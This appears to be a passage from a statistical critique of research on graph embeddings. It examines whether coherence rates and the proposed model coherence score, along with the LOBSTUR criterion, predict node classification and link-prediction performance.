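Lin and colleagues correlated the five models' coherence rates with their performance on downstream tasks, separately for each graph and relation, to find out which relations matter for those tasks. With only five models, a correlation must be above about 0.88 or below about −0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Each task has 38 correlations. For node classification, three are clearly beyond this threshold and two more are printed as exactly 0.88. Chance alone would produce about two, so these results are little better than noise. For link prediction, 17 are clearly beyond the threshold, far more than chance would explain.

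However, nine of those 17 come from Cora and CiteSeer, where the models fall into two groups. The graph neural networks predicted links with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.96, and node2vec and FastRP with one between 0.70 and 0.80. Whether a model is a graph neural network has a correlation with AUC of 0.96 on Cora and 0.99 on CiteSeer. Any relation that these networks capture better than node2vec and FastRP will therefore also have a high correlation with AUC, whether or not it helps to predict links.

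Attribute similarity is an example, with correlations of 0.95 on Cora and 1.00 on CiteSeer. In *How Do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?*, Lapenna and De Bacco (2025) trained graph neural networks to predict links and replaced each node's attributes with its row of the adjacency matrix. On six of seven graphs, including Cora and CiteSeer, the networks did about as well as with the real attributes. So they can predict links well without attributes, even where high correlations make attributes seem essential.

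The link relation shows how unstable the coefficients are:

| Graph | Correlation for link relation | Correlation for shortest path | AUC, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | −0.63 | 0.98 | 0.72–0.93 |
| CiteSeer | −0.14 | 0.99 | 0.70–0.96 |
| Brazil | −0.19 | 0.94 | 0.74–0.86 |
| USA | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Computers | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Photo | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.94–0.98 |

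A correlation coefficient can be near 1 or −1 even when models barely differ, because correlation ignores the size of the differences. The models' AUCs differ by only 0.03 on USA and 0.04 on Photo, so the values for these datasets don't show that reflecting links makes a model much worse at predicting links between airports or much better at predicting links between products.

The correlation of 0.99 for Photo also doesn't fit Lin and colleagues' statement that node2vec captures links better on this graph. There, node2vec has the lowest AUC and FastRP the highest, so the correlation can be that high only if node2vec also has the lowest coherence rate for links. The two results probably come from different vectors, because Lin and colleagues trained the models on 70% of the links for link prediction, and their appendix reports separate coherence rates for that setting. If so, hiding 30% of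 the links was enough to change which model captures links best, and a general claim such as "node2vec captures links well" is incomplete without a description of the training data.

Some patterns are more believable. Shortest path and PageRank correlate positively with both tasks on all six graphs, which is better evidence than any single coefficient. Neighbour degrees correlate with classification accuracy at 0.88 on USA and 0.78 on Brazil, higher than on the other four graphs. Lin and colleagues point out that this makes sense because an airport's label is its level of activity, which is closely related to its degree. But with five models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.78 runs from about −0.33 to 0.98, so the coefficients add little to the argument.

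Good performance on a task doesn't determine what the vectors contain either. Lapenna and De Bacco compared GAT with several statistical models of communities on CiteSeer. All had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.93, but they grouped the papers differently. One statistical model found many small communities and two others found seven, while GAT's vectors formed one dominant cluster and a few smaller ones. The researchers chose the number of clusters for GAT, but that wouldn't explain why one was so large.

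### Choosing a model without labels

Lin and colleagues combine the coherence rates into a model coherence score, which is meant to help people choose a model when they have no labels for a task:

$$\Omega_f = \sum_{r} \omega_r\, \Gamma_{r,f}$$

Here $\Gamma_{r,f}$ is model *f*'s coherence rate for relation *r*, and the weights $\omega_r$ add up to 1. Users set the weights according to the relations they care about. The paper reports correlations of 0.826 with classification accuracy and 0.725 with link-prediction AUC, but it doesn't give the weights used for these results.

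These correlations pool all six graphs, but someone choosing a model usually has only one graph. Differences between graphs account for 88% of the variation in accuracy. Average accuracy is 0.50 on Brazil and 0.91 on Photo, while the five models on Cora range only from 0.82 to 0.86. A score that gave all five models on a graph the same value would be useless for choosing between them, but its correlation with accuracy could be as high as 0.94, above the published 0.826.

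The result for link prediction is somewhat stronger. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.67, so a correlation of 0.725 requires the score to distinguish between models on at least some graphs. But over 90% of the variation between models on the same graph comes from Cora and CiteSeer, so the score may only separate graph neural networks from node2vec and FastRP.

The choice of weights can also lead users to a bad model. On the Computers graph, DGCN classified 75% of the products correctly and the other four models 88% or 89%. The correlation between accuracy and attribute similarity was −0.82, which is possible only if DGCN had the highest coherence rate for attributes. A user who gave most of the weight to attributes would therefore have chosen DGCN, the least accurate model.

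As Lin and colleagues define it, the score also uses labels, because one of the seven relations compares the labels of nodes' neighbours. They calculate the relations from training data, so this needn't reveal the test labels, but a user with no labels would have to leave that relation out. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that unsupervised methods should never use labels, even implicitly, and finds that choosing settings by their results on test labels greatly overstates performance.

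Lin and colleagues' existing results would allow a better test. One could drop the neighbour-label relation, fix the weights in advance, and subtract each graph's average from both the scores and the accuracies. The 30 remaining pairs of values would then show whether higher-scoring models are more accurate than others on the same graph, and a correlation of about 0.40 would be significant. It would also be useful to report the accuracy of the highest-scoring model on each graph. Averaged over the six graphs, choosing a model at random gives an accuracy of 0.73, always choosing GAT gives 0.77, and choosing the most accurate model for each graph gives 0.78. With these five models, choosing by any score could therefore improve only slightly on always choosing GAT.

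### Evidence from choosing settings

A model's settings can matter far more than its architecture. In *LOBSTUR*, Jeong and Donnat (2025) varied three settings of one unsupervised model on Cora, and the accuracy of a linear classifier on its vectors ranged from 30% to 73%. Their method for choosing settings assumes that good vectors should be reproducible. It makes altered copies of the graph by giving nodes the attributes and links of similar nodes. It then trains the model on two copies, applies both trained versions to a third, and measures how closely linear transformations can align the two sets of vectors. It selects the settings with the closest average alignment.

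Vectors can also be reproducible because they contain almost nothing. If all of them lie along one line, for example, they may align very well. LOBSTUR therefore excludes settings whose vectors have a stable rank below 2:

$$\text{StableRank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of vectors, largest first. A setting with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02, so it would be excluded. Three equal singular values give a stable rank of 3.

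Jeong and Donnat compared eight label-free criteria by using each to choose from the same four methods and their settings. The table gives the classification accuracy of the chosen models on the four graphs that Lin and colleagues also used. "Coherence" is a measure from linear algebra, not relation coherence. The first column gives the accuracy of one model with its default settings.

| Graph | Default | LOBSTUR | Stable rank alone | SelfCluster | Coherence |
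|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| CiteSeer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Photo | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Computers | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

No criterion was best on every graph. SelfCluster was the best on Cora but the worst of the eight on Photo and tied for worst on Computers. Coherence was the worst on Cora and the best on Computers. A criterion validated on only one or two graphs could easily fail on another.

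Jeong and Donnat report that LOBSTUR improves accuracy by 65.9% over an uninformed choice, but that choice was the default settings, which did badly on every graph. LOBSTUR and stable rank alone both average 0.68 over the six classification graphs, although stable rank doesn't need altered copies of the graph or repeated training. LOBSTUR clearly outperformed stable rank on four regression tasks, with an average score of 0.34 against 0.24.

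The altered copies of Cora also lose most of its triangles, averaging 471 compared with 1,630 in the original. Settings that produce vectors sensitive to triangles may therefore look unstable, even if triangles matter for the user's task. Jeong and Donnat acknowledge this loss and say that the method may not scale directly beyond graphs of a few thousand nodes.

Their most relevant evidence for choosing a model on a single dataset comes from three sets of biological graphs. Each set already contains several graphs, so they didn't need artificial copies. They tried eight values of one setting and chose the value with the closest alignment:

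| Data | Worst result | Chosen by alignment | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse spleen (accuracy) | 0.318 | 0.413 | 0.415 |
| Breast cancer (AUC) | 0.725 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Colorectal cancer (AUC) | 0.797 | 0.935 | 0.941 |

The choices were close to the best available in all three cases. Each row compares settings on the same data, so differences between datasets can't have inflated this result. But three datasets and one setting are a small test, and Jeong and Donnat's later results on Cora were less impressive. The settings chosen with LOBSTUR gave an accuracy of 0.65 on Cora, although at least one available combination reached 0.73.

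*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that direct comparisons of such criteria are rare for neural networks in general. Jeong and Donnat's comparison doesn't include the model coherence score. Adding it, without the neighbour-label relation, would test whether measuring relations between nodes helps people choose better settings than stable rank does, since stable rank doesn't use the graph.
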